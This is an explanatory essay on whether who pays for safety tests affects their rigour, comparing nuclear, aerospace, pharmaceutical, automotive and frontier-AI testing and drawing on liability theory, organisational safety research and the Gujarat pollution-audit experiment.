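# How the source of funding affects the rigour of safety testing in high-hazard industries

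## Who pays for safety tests, who runs them and who judges them

Safety testing is trying out a product or system under controlled conditions to learn how it might injure people before it does so in ordinary use. Weapons, spacecraft, reactors, medicines, cars, airliners and, more recently, the most capable AI models all go through it. In some fields a government pays for the tests out of taxes, and in others the maker pays, sometimes alongside insurers or through fees to a regulator. Many people assume that a state that could lose a war or a city through a faulty weapon will test until it is sure, while a firm with a launch date will test only as far as the law requires. Do states facing such stakes test harder than firms seeking profit, and if so, is the reason the source of the money or something else that comes with state programmes?

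The question matters in practice because private firms, not governments, build the most capable AI models. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. One objection to the analogy is that governments controlled nuclear technology from early on, whereas private industry dominates AI. Hatz also notes the methodological problem that nuclear history is a single case. A weapons programme differs from a drug company in its funding, secrecy, competitors and the size of the possible disaster, and one case cannot show which difference matters. Comparing several industries can show more because they combine these features in different ways.

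### Payer, tester and judge

Safety testing involves three roles that are easy to confuse. The payer funds the test, the tester carries it out, and the judge decides whether the result is good enough.

In a trial of a new medicine, different parties pay for the test, run it and judge the results. The company that hopes to sell the drug pays. It usually hires a contract research organisation, a firm that manages trials for others, and physicians at hospitals give the drug to patients and record what happens. The payer has a strong interest in a good result, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results and decides whether the company may sell the drug. An American carmaker, by contrast, can fill all three roles. It pays for the crash test, may run it in its own laboratory, and itself declares that the model meets the federal standard, a process called self-certification.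 Both tests are "industry-funded", but that term gives very little indication of what would follow from a bad result.

It also matters who picks the tester, because a payer who makes that choice can drop a tester whose findings are unwelcome without asking anyone to change a result. When a firm chooses and pays its own tester, the arrangement is called client-pays auditing. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes AI evaluators as people who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them, and reports that California lawmakers are now grappling with the resulting conflicts of interest.

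### What counts as rigour

Rigour here means how severe, independent, complete and honestly reported a test is, and whether a bad result can stop the work. An outsider can check all five.

Severity is how closely a test approaches the worst conditions of real use, and how often the tester repeats it. If each trial has a chance *p* of failing, the chance that *n* trials in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one use in a thousand goes wrong therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, applies this rule to the misuse of AI. For a developer to have the same confidence that teams with about $1 million each could not get dangerous help from a model, the 3,000 attempts would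 cost roughly $3 billion, by the essay's estimate about a hundred times the cost of a comparable drug trial. In this case the size of the budget limits rigour, whoever provides it.

Repeating a test does not help if it misses the conditions that matter. For years, outside evaluators mostly saw an AI model in its final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the gravest risks may arise earlier, while the developer's own staff are using the model, and that many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo is an evaluator seeking deeper access, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing still holds.

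Funding is only one part of independence. NASA's *IV&V Overview* describes the agency's programme of independent verification and validation, in which a second team checks that software meets its specification and its users' needs. It follows the engineering body IEEE in dividing independence into three kinds: technical, managerial and financial. Technical independence means the checkers rely on their own expertise. Managerial independence means they choose what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means an organisation other than the developer holds their budget. NASA pays for its checkers out of a directorate separate from the flight projects, although projects may also buy services directly. Checkers with a secure budget can still be dependent if a project manager decides which parts of the code they see.

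Publicly funded programmes can also face pressure to check less, even without a profit motive. A 1993 National Academies report on Space Shuttle software warned that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut independent checks when they should be adding more. In commercial AI, the proposed safeguards focus more on ownership and fees. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the companies they assess, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they are evaluating.

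The completeness of safety reporting has to be assessed separately for those who judge the tests and for the public. American nuclear weapons are the extreme case. PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* reproduces the law under which the heads of the weapons laboratories assess and report on each type of warhead every year. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense must pass those reports to the President unchanged, though they may add comments. Every submission is classified, so the public sees none of them.

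For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had deep access to Anthropic's internal evidence and published its main conclusions freely. However, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. METR kept the right to disclose the removals, and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. That disclosure is much better than silence, but readers still cannot check the reasoning. Reporting elsewhere has been thinner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the documents developers publish with new models often omit details of method and sometimes do not name the outside evaluators.

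It also matters whether bad results can stop the work. Even a severe, independent and fully published test changes little if the people in charge can carry on regardless. In drug development, according to *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, even a handful of serious adverse events can end a programme or restrict who may take the drug. Outside evaluators of AI models mostly lack that authority. They can publish their findings, but the developer decides what to do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. The best evidence that testers can stop the work is a record of launches that were delayed or products that were never released because a tester objected.

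Learning from failures is the last of the five, and it takes years to observe. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, independent checkers found problems in Shuttle and space station software well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on it. Every testing regime misses some faults. In a rigorous one, people investigate why the earlier tests missed a fault and then change those tests. Some of this work is documented. For example, the law on nuclear weapons requires each laboratory head to summarise every year the investigations of significant findings that the laboratory has opened or still has under way.

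### Rigorous tests and safe products

A good accident record is weak evidence of good testing. A design with a true failure rate of one in a million will pass almost any test, including a careless one, and its maker may take the result as proof of diligence. Disaster can also follow rigorous testing. If a drug harms none of the 3,000 people in a trial, its true rate of harm could still be nearly one in a thousand, and as many as 10,000 people could be harmed if ten million took it. Counts of known defects can make good testing look bad, because a tester who looks harder finds more. Where accidents are rare and catastrophic, as with nuclear weapons, the record may stay clean for decades whether the testing is good or bad.

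Spending is not a good substitute for measuring how hard a company looks for harm. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* estimates that safety and quality work takes 50 to 90 per cent of the research and development budget for a drug, against a low single-digit percentage for an AI model. The difference is probably real, but the drug figure covers spending before approval more broadly, including spending on abandoned candidates, many of which failed because they did not work, and on clinical trials that test effectiveness along with safety.

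### Eight arrangements in the United States

| Field | Payer | Tester | Judge | Who bears the loss if the test was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Federal government | Weapons laboratories, which contractors run; red teams from the other laboratories | Laboratory heads and the head of Strategic Command, then the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, who report to the President | The public and the armed forces; the government covers its contractors' nuclear liability |
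| Crewed spaceflight (NASA missions) | Federal government, with some company money in newer programmes | NASA centres and contractors; a separate team for critical software | NASA | The crew; NASA and the taxpayer |
| Naval reactors | Federal government | Government-owned laboratories under contract; shipyards | Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Energy Department | Ships' crews and the public; the government covers its contractors' nuclear liability |
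| Commercial reactors | Plant owner, including through fees to the regulator | Owner and suppliers, under federal inspection | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Owners and insurers up to a legal cap; beyond it, the public, unless Congress acts |
| Medicines | Drug company | Contract research organisations and hospital physicians | FDA | Patients; the company through lawsuits and lost sales |
| Cars | Carmaker; government and insurers for their own crash tests | Carmaker or a hired test house | Carmaker, by self-certification; the government checks afterwards | Occupants and other road users; insurers; the carmaker through recalls and lawsuits |
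| Airliners | Aircraft maker | Aircraft maker | Federal Aviation Administration, partly through employees of the maker whom it authorises | Passengers and crew; airlines, insurers and the maker |
| Frontier AI models | Mostly the developer; donors and governments for some outside tests | Developer; outside evaluators whom it admits; government institutes | Mostly the developer | Users and the public; the developer so far as courts hold it liable |

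The government that pays for safety tests of weapons, NASA's crewed missions and naval reactors also judges them, though the weapons programme gets a second opinion from Strategic Command, the military command that would use the weapons. In three of the commercial fields (reactors, medicines and airliners), firms pay for the tests and a separate regulator judges them. In this respect, the state programmes with the highest stakes resemble a carmaker or an AI developer more than a drug company. If they do test more rigorously, the explanation must be something other than an external judge, such as the stakes, the engineers' authority within the organisation, or the freedom to spend.

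Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) find in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that AI developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. New state laws may soon change this. The paper's list of them includes an Illinois statute that requires large developers to undergo annual third-party audits for catastrophic risk from 2028. California's law sets up a licence for evaluators but does not require any developer to hire one.

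In both public and private fields, losses often fall on someone other than the party whose test was wrong. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the owner of a commercial reactor can owe after an accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners buy $500 million of private insurance, and an industry pool raises the total to more than $16 billion. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service (2025) call the cap an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of a major accident. Supporters reply that victims gain assured and faster compensation. Firms that work on government nuclear sites have more protection. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Coverage and DOE Transport of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025) explains that the Act requires the department to indemnify its contractors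 wherever their work carries a risk of nuclear liability. PolicyRisk notes that this extends to weapons plants, national laboratories and naval reactors. A private company that helps run a weapons plant can therefore owe less after a nuclear accident than an electricity utility would.

### Why "government-funded" and "profit-driven" are mixtures

The line between state and market is blurred at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, which contractors run for the Department of Energy. The department's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists a Honeywell company as the operator of Sandia, and a partnership of the research nonprofit Battelle and two universities as the operator of Los Alamos. At Livermore, it lists the engineering firms Bechtel, Babcock & Wilcox and Amentum beside the University of California. The contracts for Los Alamos and Sandia repay the operator's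 costs and add a fee, part of which depends on performance. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the arm of the department that manages the weapons, grades that performance each year, as in its *Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) for Los Alamos. An operator's motives can also change while the payer stays the same. Defense Daily's *Returning Nuke Weapons Lab to Non-Profit Structure Key in Big Contract Win* reports that a for-profit company ran Los Alamos for about a dozen years before the nonprofit team took over in 2018. Companies also help fund federal regulators. Fees from drug makers pay for a large part of the FDA's work on medicines, and the NRC recovers most of its budget from the firms it licenses. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned corporation, runs nuclear power plants, funds itself by selling electricity, and answers to the NRC under the same rules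 as utilities with private shareholders.

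## What theory predicts about payers and rigour

Consider a developer deciding whether to run one more safety test before release. The test costs money and holds up the product, but it may uncover a fault that the developer can fix before anyone gets hurt. In the simplest economic model, the developer runs the test if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C* + *D*

where *p*₀ is the probability of an accident without the test, *p*₁ is the probability with it, *L* is the loss the developer would bear, *C* is the cost of the test and *D* is the cost of the delay.

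Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm, and a $20 million test would cut its probability from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The test is worth $90 million to society, which is 0.9 per cent of $10 billion. But a firm with $1 billion of assets can lose at most $1 billion, so it values the test at only $9 million and skips it. A state that bears all the harm runs the test, unless it values the loss from delay at more than $70 million.

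The source of the money makes little difference here. If a government gave the firm the $20 million, the firm would still refuse the test whenever the delay cost it more than $9 million. A firm with $5 billion at risk would gain $45 million from the test, and would pay for it itself as long as the delay cost less than $25 million. The decision depends on how much of the loss the decision-maker would bear and how much they would pay to avoid delay.

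Competition makes it riskier to stop and test, because a firm may lose customers to a rival and a state may face an enemy with a better weapon. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that competition pushes AI companies to advance capabilities at the expense of thorough safety work. Governments can ease this pressure on firms by requiring the same test of everyone. The political scientists Konisky and Teodoro note in *When Governments Regulate Governments* that firms can pass the cost of a rule on to customers without much harm to their competitiveness, so long as other firms must comply too. Rival states have no common regulator, so they would need a treaty and a way to verify compliance.

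### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) formally analyses gaps like the one between $90 million and $9 million. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000.

In Shavell's model, a party chooses a level of care *x*, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *ℓ*. Society does best when the party minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*ℓ*, which means spending on care until another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected harm. A party that is indifferent to risk, carries no insurance and has assets *y* smaller than *ℓ* will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. It will take too little care and enter businesses that it should stay out of. Shavell gives the example of an electric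 utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of losses because it has only $100 million to lose.

The incentive to test also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability a firm pays for any accident it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. Negligence gives the stronger incentive because a careful firm escapes liability. The difference is small in the example above. If delay cost nothing, a strictly liable firm would need about $2.2 billion at risk for the test to be worth its cost, compared with $2 billion under negligence, assuming the courts would count the test as due care.

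Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive, because the premium then reflects the whole expected harm, but Shavell says this works only if insurers can see how careful the firm is. A utility with $200 million of assets and a $1 billion policy might cut inspections and staff training if neither affected its premium, whereas without insurance it would at least have its own $200 million to protect. An insurer can easily confirm that a firm ran a safety test, but confirming that the test was severe is harder.

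Insurers may also have reasons not to inspect closely. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, describes a large reinsurer that found it could earn more by moving its premiums between currencies than by avoiding losses. It cut the number of property inspectors and encouraged the rest to sign up riskier properties.

Even a large liability gives a firm little reason to invest in safety if the amount does not depend on the firm's own conduct. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, modelled how quickly reactor owners would install safety systems that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had required after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident without setting a deadline. At the time, the Price-Anderson cap on liability was about $660 million, and every owner owed the industry pool up to $5 million per reactor after a serious accident at any plant. The model's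 average owner waited 3.81 years under those terms, and raising the payment to $65 million shortened the wait only to 3.58 years. When owners who had installed the systems also received a 30 per cent discount on that payment, the wait fell to 1.65 years. These calculated waits assume that the systems would cut the risk of an accident by a tenth.

Shavell considers other remedies, including direct safety regulation, criminal penalties and liability for parent companies. Regulation works only as well as the regulator's judgement of what to require. It also leaves firms too willing to enter a dangerous business, because a firm that follows the rules still does not pay for the harm it is expected to cause.

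### Checkers who want to be hired again

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer tests its own product. Hiring an outside tester may not help if the tester wants more work from the developer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes this conflict of interest in client-pays auditing, where an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to shade or falsify the findings.

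An auditor paid by the firm it inspects can profit from a false report. Suppose the client will bring in $100,000 in future fees, and the auditor's licence and other clients are worth $1 million. If an honest unfavourable report would lose the client, and a false one would lose the licence and all other clients if discovered, the auditor expects to make more by lying unless the chance of detection is above 10 per cent. Competition makes this worse. A firm that wants only a clean report has no reason to pay for careful measurement, so careless auditors can undercut careful ones.

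This reasoning suggests several remedies, which Duflo and colleagues combined in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. If someone other than the firm assigns the auditor, the firm cannot dismiss an honest one. A flat fee, fixed in advance, stops the auditor from charging a captive client whatever a good report is worth. Backchecks make false reports more likely to be caught, and generous pay gives the auditor more to lose. Firms could still fund all of this through a common pool, so in this theory who controls the payment matters more than whose money it is.

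Some psychologists doubt that auditors calculate in this way. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that people deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, auditors would believe their own reports, so penalties for lying would do less good and keeping auditors at a distance from the client would matter more. But a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, which Duflo and colleagues also cite, fits the business motive better. Ratings from the agency paid by the companies it rated differed more from those of the agency paid by investors where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

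### Why a state may test badly

In the worked example, the state bore the whole $10 billion loss and acted accordingly, but the officials who make real decisions bear very little of it. The manager of a weapons or spacecraft programme must find the $20 million in a fixed budget and answer for the schedule. The harm would fall on crews, taxpayers or the public, perhaps after the manager has moved on, so the manager's own *L* can be smaller than the firm's.

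The law may do little to correct this. People can sue the US federal government only where Congress has allowed it, and since 1950 the Supreme Court has barred members of the armed forces from suing it over injuries that arise from their service. A military programme that injures its crews therefore does not face the lawsuits that a carmaker faces when its product injures passengers.

Regulators also have less power over public bodies than over private firms. Konisky and Teodoro argue that a public agency finds it harder to comply with rules because it needs political approval to raise the money, whereas a private firm can usually charge its customers more. The agency also has less to lose by breaking the rules. A fine on a public body falls on the same public that the regulator serves, and the Environmental Protection Agency could not credibly threaten to put the Navy out of business. An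 agency may also have allies in the legislature. After courts held up the Tennessee Valley Authority's Tellico Dam under environmental law, Congress eventually exempted the dam.

Konisky and Teodoro's theory covers operators and regulators that are at least separate bodies. Where one agency does both jobs, the official who would stop the work may answer to the person who wants it finished. However, their theory concerns environmental rules, which a public agency may regard as a distraction from its main purpose. A government whose survival depends on a weapon has a much stronger reason to test it.

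A weapon is reliable if it detonates every time it is launched, but safe only if it never detonates otherwise. The fear of losing a war gives a state a strong motive to test reliability, while its motive to test safety depends on how much it fears its own accidents.

Secrecy can hide failures even from people who would want to fix them. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched formerly classified archives on American nuclear weapons and found what its publisher, Princeton University Press, calls a hidden history of close calls. Cover-ups had limited what the military could learn from them. Weapons laboratories can still test severely in secret by checking each other, but secrecy removes outsiders who might notice when the checks have weakened.

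### Can good organisation prevent disaster?

The models above assume that more effort buys more safety. Organisation theorists disagree about how far that is true of the most hazardous technologies.

High-reliability theory began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley. Karlene Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she founded it with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, and that Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that ran dangerous operations for years with very few disasters. They concluded that a well-designed organisation can make up for the failings of the people in it.

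The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features that Sagan attributes to this school. Leaders put safety first and make that clear to everyone, independent backups cover for one another, staff closest to a problem can act on it, and the organisation trains constantly and learns from near misses. Weick and his colleagues add habits of mind, such as a preoccupation with failure and deference to expertise over rank. According to the essay, Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe say little in their later advice to managers about a safety executive with power outside the production hierarchy, which other writers consider important. None of these features requires public money, but aircraft carriers and American air traffic control are both public operations, so they cannot show whether the same habits survive pressure from shareholders.

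Perrow's normal accident theory is less hopeful. It concerns systems that are both interactively complex, meaning that failures in different parts can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure spreads quickly to the next part with little slack to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can replace an absent one. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow holds that serious accidents in such a plant are rare but inevitable, or "normal".

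Perrow started from the accident at Three Mile Island. Four failures occurred together, three of which had happened before. Operators could easily have handled any one of them, but together they produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Over half the core melted. If Perrow is right, testing parts one at a time will miss such accidents, and adding safety devices can create new interactions. He proposes abandoning, shrinking or redesigning the worst systems.

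Perrow thinks ownership still matters. He distinguishes these system accidents from the far more common accidents caused by a single preventable failure. Production pressure makes small failures more frequent, and he sees that pressure rising with privatisation and global competition. In his account, American power companies scaled up a smaller, safer naval reactor design to an unsafe size to save money. Luck can also mislead owners of either kind. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years with the catastrophic potential of the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India, which killed thousands, but the other conditions for a catastrophe were absent each time. An owner reassured by such a record will underestimate *p*₀.

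Sagan compared the two theories by examining accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system, where high-reliability theory ought to do well, given the stakes and the military discipline. According to Perrow, Sagan found that theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, the organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and safety lost out to group interests, production pressures and "macho" values, even though the programme had no shareholders.

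The verdict Perrow reports favours his own theory, and other researchers read the evidence differently. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the near misses Sagan describes could show either that the military was lucky or that its defences worked well. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, although Perrow classes nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems. They also criticise high reliability theorists for using air traffic control as an example of culture making a tightly coupled system safe. Air traffic control is safe, they argue, largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. They conclude that risk depends on the particular design, and that engineers can often remove a hazard instead of adding backups against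 it.

### Predictions that the evidence can check

If the maker's money corrupts a test, replacing it with public money should improve the test even when nothing else changes. If control matters more, taking the choice of tester away from the maker should improve the test even when the maker still pays. Reports should also become more favourable as the tester has more business to lose.

The judgment-proof argument predicts that firms will test less as the possible harm grows relative to their assets, unless a regulator requires the test or an insurer inspects its quality. Konisky and Teodoro's theory implies that public operators will break the same safety rules more often than private ones and receive lighter penalties. If high stakes alone made states careful, public operators should break the rules less often than private ones, at least where failure would be a national disaster.

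The effect of time pressure on testing can be checked within a single programme. A government should test less when it is racing a rival or a deadline and more when the pressure eases, even though the source of funding is the same. High-reliability theory predicts that programmes with the same payer will still differ in rigour, depending on whether their leaders put safety first and their engineers have the authority to act. Normal accident theory predicts that complex, tightly coupled systems will keep producing unforeseen combinations of failures even in the best-run programmes, whoever pays for the tests.

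## Experiments that changed who pays the checker

The most direct test of these predictions is an experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat. In 2009 the state's pollution regulator let a team of economists change how some factories got their auditors and compare the auditors' readings with independent ones.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers sued the state of Gujarat for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. Gujarat's High Court responded by requiring the most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from an outside auditor, in addition to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board's existing inspections. Each plant paid the auditor who tested it, and the Board judged the results. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, a research funder that supported the experiment, nobody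 involved thought the system worked.

The audit scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could keep a client for no more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants chose and paid their own auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that the work at a typical textile plant, with three visits a year, sampling and laboratory analysis, cost about 40,000 rupees. It seems that some auditors were reporting readings they had never taken. Industry asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the Board did nothing with them.

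### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, that the researchers found eligible for these audits. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a reformed audit system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the existing one.

| | Usual system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
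|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Yearly fee | Whatever the two sides agreed, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Backchecks | None announced | A 20 per cent chance for each reading, with no warning of the visit |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From 2010, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how well readings matched the backchecks |

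Staff from engineering colleges did the backchecks. They returned to the same sampling point, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants by the same methods. The colleges held a different class of licence and never audited plants of this kind, so they did not compete with the auditors. Late in the second year, the college staff also measured a sample of plants under the usual system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions at 408 plants, including those that had filed no audit.

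### Truer reports and somewhat cleaner plants

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, and placed 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The backchecks found only 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 84 per cent of readings as within the limit, against 56 per cent in the backchecks. The gap of 29 percentage points is the paper's measure of false compliance reports.

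The reform cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent, and removed nearly 70 per cent of the average understatement of pollution levels. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still reported 39 per cent of their soot and dust readings as just below the limit, while the backchecks found 14 per cent in that range.

In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself to check whether the reform had simply attracted more honest auditors. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the reformed system. The difference within firms was smaller on a stricter measure, the distance between each audit reading and its backcheck, and could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.12). A firm may also employ several teams, so the comparison does not necessarily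 follow the same individuals.

Researchers dispute whether auditors lie knowingly. The low prices suggest that much of the misreporting was deliberate, because they imply that auditors reported measurements nobody had taken, which they must have known were false. But the reform would also have reduced any unconscious bias, since it removed both the auditor's tie to the client and the reason to please it, so the result doesn't rule out such bias.

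Plants under the reformed system also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the cut at 28 per cent. Almost all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

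The way the Board enforced the limits probably explains why. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit. So only the worst polluters had much to fear from a truthful report. If the Board had ignored bad results altogether, better audits would have given plants little reason to clean up.

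The estimated effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, since the same plants had long records of violations and other samples taken there were also high. They estimate that the reform costs around $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

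### The effect of the pool alone

For a study of funding, the experiment's main limit is that it introduced all four changes together. Plants stopped choosing their auditors at the same time as they stopped paying for audits, so nobody can tell from the results how auditors would have behaved if plants had kept paying into a common fund, or if they had stopped paying but could still pick the auditor.

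Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part of the reform separately, and they doubt that the parts would work alone. An auditor who is paid more but does not fear a backcheck can keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. Backchecks do little if plants can still choose auditors with a reputation for leniency. Random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring.

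There are hints that the accuracy bonus and the backchecks each had an effect of their own. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the accuracy bonus began. Nothing similar happened at the other plants, although something else could have changed in the same month. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck at a plant under the usual system also reported more accurately at other such plants, presumably because they realised that someone might be checking there too. There is no such separate evidence for the pool. Auditors were already reporting more pollution in the first season of 2009, so the improvement did not depend on the accuracy bonus, but the pool, the random assignment and the backchecks had all begun together.

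### Doubling the inspections

In a second experiment, run alongside the first, the same economists tested whether more checking by the regulator itself would help. They hired recently retired Board engineers and scientists to make extra visits to a random half of a larger group of plants (960 in all, according to J-PAL). Inspections in that half rose from about two a year to four. This came close to simply spending more on testing, because plants neither chose the inspectors nor paid for the visits.

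Extra inspections achieved little. In its preliminary results, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reported that the Gujarat Pollution Control Board cited plants given extra inspections for more violations and threatened more of them with closure. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero. The final analysis, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), found only a slight rise in compliance.

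Duflo and colleagues blame poor targeting. When the Board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections targeted this way led to three times as much pollution control as the same number made at random. Officials knew roughly which plants polluted most but had poor information about how much each one emitted, and the model suggests that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

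The data do not quite show that honest audits reduced pollution more than extra inspections did. The estimated effects were 0.21 standard deviations for audits and 0.1 for inspections, but the audit estimate has a margin of error of nearly 0.2 either way. The inspection trial does undermine the assumption that rigour grows in step with the number of tests, because extra visits to plants that were already fairly clean found little that the Board would punish.

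### What Gujarat kept

The Board's leadership approved the audit reform in 2012. Because the audits existed by court order, the change also needed the High Court's consent, and the Board did not adopt it until January 2015 (on the 23rd, according to 3ie). Software now assigns an auditor to each plant at random, and according to J-PAL, neither auditors nor officials have any say in the match. Plants again pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed and they do not choose the auditor.

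That makes the permanent scheme a closer match than the experiment to an industry that funds its own checking without controlling it. The scheme could help show whether the maker's money does harm once the maker no longer chooses the checker, but the Board left out the repeat measurements needed to find out. 3ie found that, as of 2019, officials read through the audit reports but nobody repeated the measurements on site. A former official said the Board had adopted the practicable suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspected that the reasons were a shortage of staff or money and the influence of existing auditors. By the economists' reasoning, a randomly assigned auditor whom nobody rechecks can still skip the sampling and keep the fee.

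Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the scheme but changed nothing, and as of 2019 their plants still declared their own compliance once a year. Then, in August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules that call for the random assignment of auditors. The rules bar auditors from having financial ties to the firms they audit, but leave the fee and how it is paid to later guidelines. The wording is also inconsistent, because an auditor's listed tasks include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the firm being audited. Policy Circle's commentary *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argued that the new system would also need pooled fees and repeat audits. In June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, presented the audits as a way to curb illegal mining, according to *Third-Party Audits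 Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

### Experts who know which side hired them

Pollution auditors could lie because they knew, or could easily have found out, the true number. Many safety judgements have no such number, and in those cases a tester may favour the payer without noticing. Psychologists have tested this by giving experts the same evidence and the same fee, and changing only the side they seemed to be working for.

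Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same case files. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Each expert scored the offenders on two standard scales, one for psychopathy and one for the risk of reoffending. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size puts the average prosecution expert above about 80 per cent of the defence experts. The effect was larger on the psychopathy scale, which leaves more to the expert's judgement, than on the reoffending scale, which relies mostly on facts such as age and past convictions.

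This evidence is cleaner than Gujarat's on one point, because the researchers actually paid all the experts, and every expert did the same work. The only thing the experts could gain from giving a particular score was, perhaps, the good opinion of a lawyer who might hire them again.

Accountants show a similar pattern. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe giving 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined that they had been hired by the company, and others by an outside firm doing business with it. The first group was on average 30 per cent more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules, even though no fee was at stake.

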